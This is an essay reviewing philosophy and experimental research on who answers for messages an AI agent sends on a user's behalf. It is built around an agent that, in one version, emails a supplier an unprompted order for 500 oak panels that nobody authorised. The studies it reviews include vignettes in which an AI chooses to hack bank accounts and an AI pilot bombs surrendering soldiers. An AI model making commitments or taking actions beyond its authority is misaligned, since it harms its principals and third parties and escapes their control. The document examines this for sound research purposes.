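The difficulty is in identifying the principal. The agent chooses the words in every version, so authorship can't distinguish them. Few people think a minister's speech belongs to the speechwriter, and Ana's approved draft doesn't belong to the agent either, whether or not she feels she wrote it.

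The roles may also be useful beyond speech. Sidnell's *Reframing Footing* discusses the anthropologist Paul Kockelman's proposal to extend them to all human action. If the agent had ordered the panels through the supplier's website without writing to anyone, it would still make sense to ask whose order it was.

### What a speaker takes on

To assert something is to put it forward as true. Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* explains why this makes a speaker accountable. She commits herself to the claim and gives her audience permission to rely on it, so they can call her to account if she doesn't believe it or doesn't act accordingly. According to Williams and Bayne's *Chatting with Bots* (2024), people then expect her to defend the claim against reasonable challenges, explain her reasons, avoid contradicting herself, and retract the claim if it turns out to be unsupported.

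The oak email contains an assertion about the company's stock and a promise to buy. Löhr points out in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that assertions and promises both create obligations to particular people. The buyer whom the supplier turned away also lost out, but the promise wasn't made to him, so he can't demand that the company keep it.

Another approach is to ask for the grounds of a statement. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich, 2026) considers a citizen who asks a reliable chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption. It argues that in such high-stakes matters, a flat yes or no requires a certificate that auditors can check and the public can contest. A stock report attached to the oak email would similarly support the claim about running out, but it would do little for the promise, because someone still has to keep a promise however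 good the reasons for making it.

### Can the agent vouch for the email itself?

If the agent could assert and promise in its own right, all three versions would have a speaker, and the case that it can is stronger than it may sound. Williams and Bayne note that being informative is arguably part of what chatbots are for. Chatbots also seem to ask, warn and pretend, and the common complaint that they "hallucinate" presupposes that they sometimes present falsehoods as facts. When a user challenges a claim, a chatbot will often defend it, explain it or take it back, much as a person who had asserted it would.

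Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever suspect that existing theories of assertion are too closely tied to human beings, and expect theorists to find a notion of "saying" that fits machines. Williams and Bayne reply that Cappelen and Dever neither develop such a notion nor show that it would be better than the existing ones.

Most of the objections concern what asserting seems to require beyond behaviour, namely understanding the words, being able to believe or disbelieve them, and intending to say them. Ants that happened to trace "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand would not be asserting anything. On Paul Grice's influential account, a speaker also intends her audience to form a belief partly because they recognise her intention, which requires some understanding of other minds.

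Butlin and Viebahn (2025) raise an objection in *AI assertion* that bears more directly on accountability. They argue that an entity can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents it deals with can sanction it. A language model trained only to predict text doesn't meet the first condition. Further training for correctness may change that, but people still can't sanction the model.

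According to Williams and Bayne, a speaker can be sanctioned only if her audience keeps track of her credibility, she is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for her. People can track how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings may make it sensitive to their judgements, but losing credibility isn't bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to complaints, but pressing the button doesn't punish it. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that having interests probably requires being conscious or caring about something, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either condition.

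Someone could dispute this account of interests, and future systems might satisfy it, but that hardly matters to the supplier. If the supplier stops trusting emails from Ana's address, the company loses credibility, which matters because the company will need timber again next year. So the supplier can sanction somebody for a false statement, even if it can't sanction the agent.

Other philosophers look for a middle category. In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, Freiman and Miller (2020) reject the view that only people can assert, but they also deny that machines do it in the same way. They say that a machine can "quasi-assert" when its makers have designed it to produce an output that comes across much as a person's testimony would, and that conforms to a similar norm. An automated airport gate announcement qualifies, since passengers learn the gate from it just as they would from an employee's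 announcement.

Freiman and Miller kept the "quasi" because machines were not playful, followed scripts in narrow contexts, made different kinds of errors from people, and lacked moral worth. They tied these differences to the technology of the time. Current language models joke and move easily between subjects, so the points about playfulness and scripts no longer hold. The point about moral worth matters more for accountability, and a model's fluency doesn't show whether it has moral worth.

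Freiman and Miller also discuss an objection from Sanford Goldberg that counts against attributing a machine's message to its makers. A thermometer's makers may vouch for its general reliability, but not for its reading that a particular child has a temperature of 38.2°C. Freiman and Miller answer that human messengers often vouch for no more than the makers do. In their example, a Constable Azoulay asks after his wife Betty through a chain of neighbours, and the reply "She's fine" comes back the same way. The neighbours who relay the reply are responsible only for passing it on accurately.

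This is true, but the chain ends with Betty, who knows how she is and vouches for it. The approved draft can be traced back to Ana, who read it and chose to send it, but the unprompted email can't be traced back to anyone who meant it.

Other positions fall between yes and no. Williams and Bayne call chatbots "proto-asserters", by analogy with how the ability to assert develops. Marsili argues in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI* that artificial utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) treats chatbot speech as make-believe. That may fit someone who knowingly chats with a machine for fun, but the supplier turned away a real buyer and wasn't pretending.

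All of these positions are limited because they depend on what kind of thing the agent is, which is the same in all three versions of the email. The agent is the speaker in all three if it can make assertions and in none if it can't. Neither answer explains why it matters so much that Ana read the draft.

### Speaking through a proxy

*Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (Nickel, 2013) divides responsibility for a message between machine and human. The machine supplies the message's content and form, but its force, meaning what it does as a statement or a promise, traces back to a person or company. Nickel was writing about systems such as route planners. Perhaps no human had ever considered the directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk before Google Maps produced them, so their content comes from the system. But he thinks it would be absurd to hold the computer accountable for what it asserts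 or promises.

Nickel uses the example of an errand. Bart sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy whole wheat flour and leaves the details to her. If somebody asks why she bought it, Bart is the one who should answer. This model fits the approved draft well. It also fits the standing instruction, since Ana sent the agent for oak much as Bart sent Lisa for flour. The unprompted email is more like Lisa buying a bicycle, which Bart never asked for. Nickel holds Bart responsible only "so long as Lisa did her job adequately".

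Nickel recognizes that a company could exploit this. If its ticket-selling system overlooked a price rise, the company might claim that the sales weren't binding because they didn't reflect its intentions. He expects law and convention to settle part of the question, and allows that the answer may otherwise be "nobody at all". His account therefore doesn't identify a speaker where no rule assigns responsibility, though he recommends appointing one.

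Ludwig, writing about human spokespeople, sets stricter conditions. The principal must authorise the spokesperson, and the audience must understand the arrangement and know who has the authority. When Kevin Lewis denied on Barack Obama's behalf that the Obama White House had ordered surveillance of any US citizen, the denial counted as Obama's. If a principal has a spokesperson pass on something the principal knows to be false, the principal is the one who lies.

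An email under Ana's name doesn't meet Ludwig's condition about the audience, because the supplier doesn't know a proxy is involved. Ana still asserted the approved draft herself, because she read the words and sent them, with the agent as her speechwriter. The other two versions can't count as proxy assertion under his account until the company tells the supplier that an agent writes on its behalf. An email footer could do that, but it wouldn't settle what the agent has authority to promise.

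If the company has told its suppliers, Ludwig's discussion of spokespeople who choose their own words gives a fairly precise answer for the standing instruction. The principal is committed to the gist of what he wanted to convey, but can disavow details more specific than anything he intended. Ana intended the company to reorder oak, so the company is committed to that. But it may disown the 500, because she had no number in mind. This is awkward for the supplier, who can't fill an order without a quantity.

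A principal can also disavow anything a spokesperson says that goes beyond their authority. When Sean Spicer said in 2017 that even Hitler hadn't sunk to using chemical weapons, nobody took the Trump administration to be committed to that claim. The unprompted email goes beyond anything Ana authorised, so the company can disavow all of it.

But Ludwig thinks silence may often count as endorsement, provided the principal clearly knows what the spokesperson said and has had a chance to object. If Ana finds the email in her sent folder on Tuesday and hasn't objected by Friday, it may well have become the company's promise, though the supplier has no way of knowing whether she has seen it.

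It is also unclear whether an AI agent can be a proxy at all, since on Ludwig's account a spokesperson has to play her role intentionally. Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, argue that some artificial speakers meet the mental conditions for the role, and that they typically speak for their human creators. For the oak email, the creator is the developer, who has no use for oak and so is a poor choice of principal. Butlin and Viebahn deny that language models can assert for themselves, but accept that people can use AI to generate proxy assertions.

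Williams and Bayne object that a typical chatbot conversation, unlike an errand, has no obvious principal. This objection is strong when somebody asks a general-purpose chatbot about the capital of Chad, but weaker when an agent sends an email from a company's address with an employee's name at the bottom.

### The message as a joint product

Ferreira (2020), in *Technology-Mediated Communication As Co-Production Between Humans and Machines*, argues that people and algorithms produce some messages together, with no single speaker, and that others should judge these messages as the work of a group, as they would a committee's report. Ferreira's example involves GPT-2, an early language model that wrote a news story about unicorns and gave them four horns. A person could correct the number of horns and feed the text back for the model to continue, which would give the pair an ability that the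 model lacked on its own.

The idea draws on Kirsten Martin's work on algorithms in organisations. As Ferreira presents it, responsibility for an algorithm's errors shifts to users if they can see and correct the errors, but stays with the developer if users have no real prospect of doing so.

By this test, Ana is responsible for the figure of 500 in the approved draft, because she could have changed it. Responsibility for the false claim about running out is harder to assign, because the claim looks plausible and she would have had to check the warehouse to catch it. The developer couldn't have caught it either, because the mistake was in the company's stock list.

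In the other two versions, Ana couldn't correct anything before the email went out, which is a reason to hold the developer more responsible. That may be right when deciding who should improve the agent, but it is a strange answer to give the supplier, because the developer never offered to buy wood.

Ferreira holds the group itself responsible if it meets conditions taken from the philosopher Stephanie Collins. The group must have its own procedure for making decisions and have assigned the roles needed to carry them out. Each member in a role must have some systematic influence over the decisions, be committed to abiding by them, and learn enough about them to do so. The AI agent doesn't have to be a member, because it can count as one of the group's resources.

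The approved draft meets these conditions fairly easily. The standing instruction probably does too, if someone reviews the rule and sees the orders sent under it. The unprompted email is harder to reconcile with the conditions about influence and information, because Ana had no say in the decision to order and couldn't prepare for a delivery she didn't know about. Ana's company may be a responsible group in general and still have sent this email outside its own procedures.

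The supplier also has to be able to find the group. A team of Ana and her software has no bank account, so in practice the group has to be the company.

### When nobody meant to say it

Löhr thinks machine speech creates a "speech act responsibility gap", even if sceptics are right that machines such as self-driving cars create no gap. When a statement is false or a promise goes unkept, the hearer looks for the speaker who owes her something. The speaker seems to be the chatbot, which can't bear the responsibility, and nobody else seems to have taken it on. He doesn't think proxy theories can close the gap. He concludes that either chatbots don't really speak or people need a broader concept of responsibility, and he prefers to broaden the concept.

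Löhr's main example is a future household assistant that tells its user the wrong start time for a film because it has looked up Hong Kong, then promises to be more careful. The user has nobody but the machine to talk to, so it is natural for her to feel that the machine owes her an apology. The supplier, however, is dealing with a company, and would still have 500 unsold panels after an apology from the agent. Löhr's proposal therefore seems much better suited to companions than to business email.

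Sparrow and colleagues (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, hold instead that machines can't assert, because asserting is an action that only a moral agent can perform. They warn that AI may prevent us from attributing testimony to human beings, or leave individuals responsible for claims they never asserted. The unprompted email seems to force a choice between these dangers. The supplier relied on a statement that belonged to no one if the company can disown the email, but if the name at the bottom determines whose statement it is, Ana has made a promise she didn't know about.

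The choice is easier if the company, rather than Ana, answers for the email. Organisations already act through others. Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, gives the example of a company that files for bankruptcy through a law firm. Ludwig adds in a footnote that a principal can authorise someone to make commitments for him that he never specifically intended, as with a general power of attorney.

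If Ana's company committed in advance to answer for its agent's emails up to a stated limit, that commitment could work in the same way. An unprompted email within the limit would then be the company's promise, even though nobody there had meant to make it. Courts can sometimes reach the same result without any announcement, through the doctrine of apparent authority. If the limit were 100 panels, the supplier would have known to call Ana before turning the other buyer away.

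## Experiments on messages written with AI help

The supplier will judge Ana when the oak email arrives, and her manager will judge her if it causes trouble, whichever theory of the email is right. Researchers have run experiments on such judgements for several years. Most of these experiments concern AI-mediated communication, in which people communicate with each other using messages that an AI system suggests, edits or writes. A person nearly always sees the text before it goes out, so the results apply most directly to autocomplete and to Ana's approved draft.

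### When the AI takes some of the blame

In *AI as a moral crumple zone*, Hohenstein and Jung (2020) had 113 students at an American university chat by phone with someone they believed was another student. The partner actually worked for the researchers and followed a script. After five minutes of small talk, each pair had ten minutes to agree on a ranking of nine people. The top five would get places in a lifeboat.

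The experiment had a 2 × 2 design, which independently varied the messaging app and the confederate's behaviour. Some students used WhatsApp, while others used Google Allo, a now-discontinued app that offered "smart replies", short AI-written responses that a user could send with one tap. The confederate either went along with the student, with messages such as "Sounds good", or kept objecting until the time ran out, with messages such as "That is wrong".

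Afterwards, the students divided responsibility for the outcome in percentages that had to add up to 100, and rated how much they trusted their partner. Hohenstein and Jung analysed 98 of the conversations after excluding 15 as linguistic outliers.

| Average answer | WhatsApp | Allo |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's responsibility, failed conversation | 83.5% | 64.0% |
| Student's own responsibility, failed conversation | 16.5% | 20.1% |
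| Partner's responsibility, successful conversation | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Trust in partner, failed conversation | 1.92 | 3.04 |
| Trust in partner, successful conversation | 4.80 | 5.76 |

When the conversation failed, students blamed their partner much less if they were using Allo. The choice of app accounted for about 11% of the variation in that blame (η² = 0.11). After the most extreme answers were discarded, students assigned the AI an average of 7.5% of the responsibility. Since the shares had to add up to 100, the ordinary average must have been about 16%, which suggests that a few students blamed the AI heavily and most blamed it little or not at all. When the conversation succeeded, the AI's share was not reliably different from zero.

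This reverses the pattern in Elish's cases, where people such as the pilots of Flight 447 were blamed for a failure of automation. Here the students blamed the software for a person's behaviour, even though the confederate never used a smart reply. The students couldn't know this, since Allo did not mark which messages came from a suggestion. The possibility that the AI was involved was apparently enough for them to blame it.

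The design has a problem, though, because only the Allo students could assign a share to "AI". Offering an extra option encourages people to use it, and any share they give it must come out of someone else's. So the experiment can't show that students would have thought of blaming the AI if it hadn't been listed.

The trust ratings don't have this problem, and they were also higher for the partner on Allo, with effect sizes of 0.12 in failed conversations and 0.09 in successful ones. Hohenstein and Jung had predicted the opposite. They suspect that the overwhelmingly cheerful smart replies primed the students to feel more trusting. If they are right, Ana has little reason to expect the same benefit, because the supplier reading her email sees no cheerful suggestions.

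### Warm messages lose their warmth

Another possibility is that readers can infer less about a sender from a message written with AI help. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, call this the "signal diagnosticity" explanation. An apology that someone wrote alone suggests that she is sorry enough to find the words, and an accusation she wrote alone suggests that she is cold. If an AI helped with either, the reader should draw a weaker conclusion about her.

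Across two studies, 399 people imagined working on a neighbourhood fair with a friend called John and then read a message from him. Some saw a label saying that AI had helped write parts of the message. ChatGPT had generated all the messages, and the wording was the same with and without the label.

In the first study, 119 participants rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to communicate as John did. Khadpe and colleagues divided the rating for a warm person by the sum of the two ratings, so a score of 0.5 means that both were rated equally likely. Without the label, an apology scored 0.75 and a message blaming the participant scored 0.39. With it, both scored 0.50. The label's effect depended significantly on the type of message (interaction F(1,115) = 20.10, p < 0.001, η² = 0.15).

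The second study, with 280 participants, added thanks and bragging and asked directly how warm John seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| John's message | Warmth without label | Warmth with AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The interaction was again significant (F(3,272) = 7.94, p < 0.001, η² = 0.08), but only the falls for thanks and apologies were significant on their own. The small rises for bragging and blame could easily be chance, as could the change for blame in the first study. There is therefore good evidence that an AI label undermines warm messages, but only weak evidence that it softens cold ones.

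A simpler explanation fits these results about as well. People may give a sender credit for the effort of writing something kind, and the label may take away that credit, which a brag never earns. The studies do count against the idea that an AI label makes the sender seem colder whatever the message. When Khadpe and colleagues asked why John had used AI, about half of the reasons they coded were that he needed help finding the words, and only 9 of 145 reflected badly on his character. He did seem less competent with the label, with a rating of 4.09 against 4.70 without it.

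Khadpe and colleagues think their account helps to explain what happened on Allo. It fits the failed conversations, where a hostile message would be weaker evidence about the partner if an AI might have shaped it, but not the successful ones. A friendly message should also have been weaker evidence, yet students trusted their partner more.

For Ana, the label would probably matter most after the mistake, when she apologizes for cancelling the order for oak. The supplier may well take the apology less seriously if the label shows that her software helped to write it. A label on the order itself would matter less, because an order conveys little warmth anyway.

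### Less credit, the same blame

In 2023, Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed that generative AI creates a credit–blame asymmetry. Someone who produces a good text with AI has usually used less effort and skill, so it is harder for her to earn full credit. But she still deserves blame for a bad text if she was careless, and using AI doesn't make her any less careless.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, asked 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore to rate, from 0 to 100, how much credit or blame a fictional blogger called Robin deserved for a post. Robin either wrote the post by hand, had a standard language model write it, or used a model personalised by further training on Robin's earlier writing. The post contained either useful information or harmful disinformation, and in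 every version Robin skimmed it and then published it.

| Change in Robin's rating | US | UK | China | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit: standard model instead of no AI | −24.7* | −18.5* | −11.8* | No data |
| Credit: personalised instead of standard | +17.6* | +14.3* | +5.1 | +17.6* |
| Blame: standard model instead of no AI | +5.5 | +11.4* | −3.1 | No data |
| Blame: personalised instead of standard | −2.7 | +1.8 | +5.3* | +3.7 |

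An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. Singapore has no figures for writing without AI because a programming error spoiled that part of the survey.

Personalising the model raised Robin's credit for a useful post in every country except China, where the rise was too small to be significant. Personalisation generally did not affect blame for a harmful post. Participants in China blamed Robin slightly more for using the personalised model, but this difference was no longer significant once Earp and colleagues controlled for experience with language models and attitudes to technology. Unlike participants elsewhere, British participants blamed Robin more for using either kind of model than for using none, by 11 points for the standard model and 13 for the personalised one.

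The American and Chinese results for the standard model match the proposed asymmetry, because credit fell while blame stayed about the same. The British results are harsher than proposed, since Robin lost credit for a good post and also got more blame for a bad one. With a personalised model, most of the asymmetry disappears outside the UK, because Robin got about as much credit as when writing by hand.

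Robin also received more blame than credit in every condition, even when Robin used no AI, so this result supports the proposal less than it seems to. Earp and colleagues also warn that people may use credit and blame scales differently.

In the Allo experiment, by contrast, the possible involvement of AI reduced the blame on a person. The results probably differ because the studies asked different questions. Hohenstein and Jung had students divide a fixed amount of responsibility, some of which they could assign to the AI. Earp and colleagues asked only about Robin, so a participant could blame Robin fully and still think badly of the software. Robin had also plainly chosen to publish, and one American participant said, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility."

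Ana's approved draft is much like Robin's post. This evidence suggests that if she skims the draft and sends it, her manager will give her less credit for a good deal on oak than if she had written the email herself, and at least as much blame for a bad deal.

### Signing what the AI wrote

Senders also judge themselves. For *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people in July 2022 to produce postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. Each participant wrote one without AI, changed up to 30 words in one written by the language model GPT-3, chose one of three AI postcards, and accepted another without choosing or editing it. They then posted all four on a website with a blank author field.

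Participants tended to say that the AI postcards belonged to the AI, with no significant difference between the three methods (editing, choosing and accepting). Yet for each method, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned AI in the author field. Draxler and colleagues call this the "AI ghostwriter effect", after ghostwriters, who write speeches and memoirs for other people to sign.

In a second study, 96 participants received postcards that supposedly came from either an AI or a human ghostwriter called Sasha, though GPT-3 had written them all. This time they chose the author from a menu, crediting the human ghostwriter in 79 cases and the AI in 71. They also felt slightly more ownership of a text if they thought an AI had written it, and some said this was because AI is only a tool.

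The share of people naming the AI rose from about a fifth in the first study to about three quarters in the second. The studies differed in several ways, but the menu is the most likely reason for the rise, because it showed people that "AI" was an acceptable answer. How people felt about the text mattered less. In the second study, the correlation between feeling that a postcard belonged to the AI and naming the AI as an author was only 0.24. Ordinary email has no such menu, and its sender field shows Ana's name by default, whatever she feels about the text.

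One participant thought people didn't need to mention the AI if they reviewed the text before sending it. That would excuse Ana for the approved draft, but not for the unprompted email. The postcards are an easy case, though, because nobody received them and they described a trip nobody had taken.

Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people to describe one recent task done with AI that felt like their own and one that didn't. People tended to feel that work was theirs when they had led it, gone back and forth with the AI, or rewritten its text, but not when they had only approved the AI's suggestions. Not understanding the output also weakened their sense of ownership.

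This was an exploratory survey, but experiments on writing with AI are consistent with its findings. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) summarises earlier findings that the less people write, the less they feel they own the text. According to *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), requiring people to write longer prompts can restore some of their sense of ownership.

Ana may still be answerable for an email that doesn't feel like hers. In *Owning what one did not make*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish between feeling that a text is one's own, feeling in control of it, and feeling answerable for it, which often go together when people write for themselves. In their example, a manager who approves an email that a secretary wrote remains responsible for letting it go out.

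Their paper is conceptual, and its two hypotheses about responsibility are untested. One is that people who feel less control over a text will feel less answerable for it, even if their duties are the same. Hong and colleagues expect this link to be stronger when people see the AI as an intentional contributor. They base the hypothesis partly on an experiment in which people who attributed intentions to a robot felt less in control of a task they shared with it. If the hypothesis is right, people whose agents act most independently may feel least obliged to explain what those agents sent.

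The other hypothesis is that replacing a human helper with an AI will reduce the credit observers give a person more than it reduces the blame. Earp and colleagues compared using AI with working alone, so their results seem to support this hypothesis but don't properly test it. A proper test would also need a condition in which Robin had a human assistant write the post. Draxler and colleagues did compare an AI with a human ghostwriter, but they asked senders about their own texts and didn't ask observers about the senders.

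### What disclosure costs the sender

Senders have some reason not to disclose that they used AI. In Wei and colleagues' survey, people's willingness to disclose it often had little to do with whether they felt the work was theirs, and depended more on community norms and fear of losing credit.

That fear seems reasonable. In 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. They attribute this to lower perceived legitimacy, roughly the sense that the person has not done the work properly. Trust fell whether or not participants already suspected AI use, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026). *LLM or Human?* (2026) adds that the drop was smaller among people with a favourable view of AI.

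*Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which recipients took a sender's AI use as a sign of low effort and insincerity. The type of message also matters, since people who use AI writing tools consider them acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for personal ones.

The best evidence on business email comes from Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026), in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*. Their 547 participants read a message in favour of remote work from someone called JT, as either a work email or a social media post. The researchers then told them that JT had written it alone, that JT had used an AI tool to refine it, or that an AI tool had written it without JT's help or oversight. Participants rated JT's trustworthiness from 1 to 7.

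| Who wrote JT's message | Work email | Social media post |
|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.53 | 5.59 |
| JT with AI assistance | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| AI alone, without JT's oversight | 4.11 | 4.15 |

In work email, AI assistance made no significant difference to trust in JT, but trust was about 1.4 points lower when the AI wrote the email alone. On social media, even AI assistance lowered trust.

Participants also rated the importance of disclosing AI use at 5.40 out of 7, and predicted that disclosure would barely affect their opinion of a text. Sahebi and colleagues call the gap between this prediction and the lower ratings for AI a "disclosure paradox", and worry that it gives people a reason to hide their use of AI. They acknowledge that they inferred the paradox by comparing the two sets of answers and did not vary disclosure itself.

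The researchers, not JT, also revealed that AI was used. So the experiment shows how much it hurts a sender when people know she used AI, which may differ from how much it hurts her to admit it. Recipients might respect an admission, or they might punish a sender more if they found out some other way. A company deciding whether to add a footer disclosing AI use to its emails would need to know whether either is true.

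*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reports an experiment with 40 news readers in which a detailed account of AI use reduced trust and subscriptions, while a one-line notice did not. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Both kinds of disclosure made readers check sources more often, and for the supplier such checking could be the main benefit. If the supplier sees the footer and calls Ana before turning the other buyer away, it avoids the loss, whether or not it trusts her less.

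Even so, disclosing AI use doesn't settle who will take responsibility for a message, as *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) also argues. JT's readers knew what had produced the email but didn't know whether JT would stand by it.

### From approved drafts to messages nobody read

The findings about ownership probably apply best to an agent that sends messages its user hasn't seen. If people tend to disown text they merely approve, they are unlikely to feel much ownership of text they have never read. But even the least involved participants in Draxler and colleagues' study saw each postcard and posted it themselves. Ana might first learn about the unprompted email when the supplier rings about delivery, and these experiments didn't measure how accountable someone in that position feels.

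The findings about blame are harder to apply to Ana's unprompted email. Participants often explained their blame by saying that Robin should have checked the post before publishing it, but Ana had no chance to check the email before it went out. People might blame her less because she didn't choose to send it, or more because she let software write to suppliers without checking what it wrote. Both reactions seem natural, and Earp and colleagues' results can't show which would be stronger.

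Readers can probably infer even less about the sender's character from an AI label if she wrote none of the message. Khadpe and colleagues' label stated only that AI had helped with parts of the message, so extending their finding to a whole email is a plausible guess. The effect also matters less for an order than for an apology, because the supplier needs to know whether the company will pay, not whether Ana is a warm person.

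JT's AI-only email is the closest match, since the researchers said that JT had given it no oversight. The experiment suggests that people will accept AI help with business email but will trust a sender much less if she leaves the writing entirely to software. But in this condition the AI wrote the whole text and JT also didn't supervise it. No condition had the AI write everything and JT then read and approve it, as happens with Ana's approved draft. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the lost trust a sender would regain by reading the draft.

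A brief label may not help the supplier tell these cases apart. Sahebi and colleagues cite a study by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, in which people doubted headlines labelled as AI-generated because they assumed no human had been involved. A footer on Ana's emails could make the supplier treat a draft she had read carefully like one nobody had read.

Some recipients will also miss the disclosure. The researchers told some participants that AI alone had written JT's message. Moments later, 22% of them failed a question about who had written it, and about three quarters of those answered that a human had. The supplier, busy and reading a signed email, would be at least as likely to assume that Ana wrote it.

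The experiments also asked participants for opinions, whereas the supplier had to make a decision. Participants said they would be less likely to use JT's email in forming their own view of remote work if AI alone wrote it (4.23 out of 7) than if JT alone wrote it (5.55). But Khadpe and colleagues cite research in which people found arguments just as persuasive when they believed an AI had written them, even though they trusted the source less. The supplier could think less of Ana for using an agent and still believe that her company wanted 500 panels.

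## Experiments on how people divide blame among user, AI and developer

Nobody read the unprompted oak email before it went out. If the order falls through, the supplier can blame Ana, her company, the agent or the firms that built it. Researchers have tested how people assign blame in such cases, mostly by asking them to read a short invented story in which an AI system causes harm and then rate or divide the blame. The stories are more often about hacked banks, deleted files and a bombing than about messages. But in many of them, as with the oak order, a person wants something and the software gets it in a harmful way.

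### What the user asked for

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with people in the UK and the US. In the first, 50 participants read about Henry Brown, who asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decides to hack hundreds of bank accounts, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. Participants rated Brown and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100. The average blame rating was 78.4 for the AI and 45 for Brown. Participants also saw the AI as more of a cause of the losses than Brown and as better able to foresee them.

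They might have blamed the AI because it carried out the hack or because it chose to hack. The second experiment, with about 160 participants, separated these possibilities by keeping the hack the same and changing Brown's part in it.

| What Brown did | Blame for Brown | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Told the AI to make money by hacking the bank | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Told the AI to make money, and the AI chose to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 |
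| Only mentioned wanting funds for a political campaign, and the AI decided both to get money and to hack for it | 49.4 | 73.2 |

When Brown ordered the hack, participants blamed him far more than the AI that carried it out. They also rated him as more of a cause, so they seem to have given more weight to ordering the hack than to carrying it out. Carro and Lagnado contrast this with an earlier study of two humans, in which people generally saw the person who carried out a harmful plan as more of a cause than the person who instigated it. They suggest that a human accomplice can refuse, whereas participants may have seen the AI as a tool under Brown's control.

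Giving the AI even more autonomy changed little. In the last version, Brown didn't ask the AI to do anything, yet his blame stayed at about 49. The groups were small enough that the experiment could have missed a difference of around ten points. Even so, it would be odd to blame a man who only talked about his plans as much as one who told the software to make money quickly. Perhaps participants gave Brown a middling score because the survey included a question about him and the trouble began with something he said.

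Ana's unprompted email is closest to the second version, since she set a goal and the agent chose the means. On this evidence, people would blame the agent more than her, but still blame her a fair amount. If she had dictated a promise she knew the company wouldn't keep, they would blame her much more.

### The same act by a person

In their third experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. The table compares the blame that a human and an AI received in the same role.

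| Instruction | Role | Blame if a human has the role | Blame if the AI has the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hack the bank" | Gives the instruction | 86.7 | 57.3 |
| "Hack the bank" | Does the hacking | 87.1 | 47.4 |
| "Make money" | Gives the instruction | 49.7 | 25.9 |
| "Make money" | Chooses to hack and does it | 93.9 | 73.7 |

The human got more blame in every row, by 20 to 40 points. When the AI chose to hack the bank, participants blamed it more than Brown, but less than they blamed Brown for making the same choice.

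Two older studies also put a human and a machine in the same role. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021), 513 Americans read about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was either an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that makes its own decisions. When people in the area fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company, whether or not it knew about the pollution. They blamed the company about as much as the employee, which suggests that the supplier could easily blame Ana's company instead of Ana.

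Stuart and Kneer also found that participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when heavy rain diluted the fertilizer and nobody fell ill. They favor the explanation that once somebody has been harmed, people look for a human who can really answer for it. But the evidence for this pattern is weak, because the difference was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078).

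*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) adapts Sparrow's example of an autonomous weapon. A general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot is either an experienced human or an AI system that makes its own decisions. The 307 participants, from the US, Japan and Germany, rated the moral responsibility of the pilot and the general from 1 to 7. The table gives the differences in ratings, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

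| Difference in moral responsibility | US | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pilot compared with AI pilot | +0.62 | +0.80 | +1.22 |
| General who sent the AI compared with general who sent the human | +0.58 | +0.70 | +0.73 |

Participants held the AI pilot less responsible than the human pilot, and they held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI. When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings for pilot and general, the average was about the same in both versions. Participants seem to have shifted responsibility from the AI to the person who deployed it.

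The AI pilot's average responsibility rating was above the midpoint of the scale in the US and Germany, and not clearly different from it in Japan. This counts against Sparrow's assumption that people will refuse to hold a machine morally responsible. Kneer and Christen also say their results support Danaher's prediction of a retribution gap. That goes a little far, because they asked who was responsible, not whether anyone should be punished.

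In the oak order, the person most like the general is whoever at Ana's company decided to let software write to suppliers. That person might get more blame if the agent makes a bad promise than if a junior buyer makes the same one.

### Adding the developer

In their fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a careless developer to the bank story. In the version where Brown orders the hack, the developer had found in testing that the system could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants rated Brown's blame at 87.5, the developer's at 77.8 and the AI's at 49.2.

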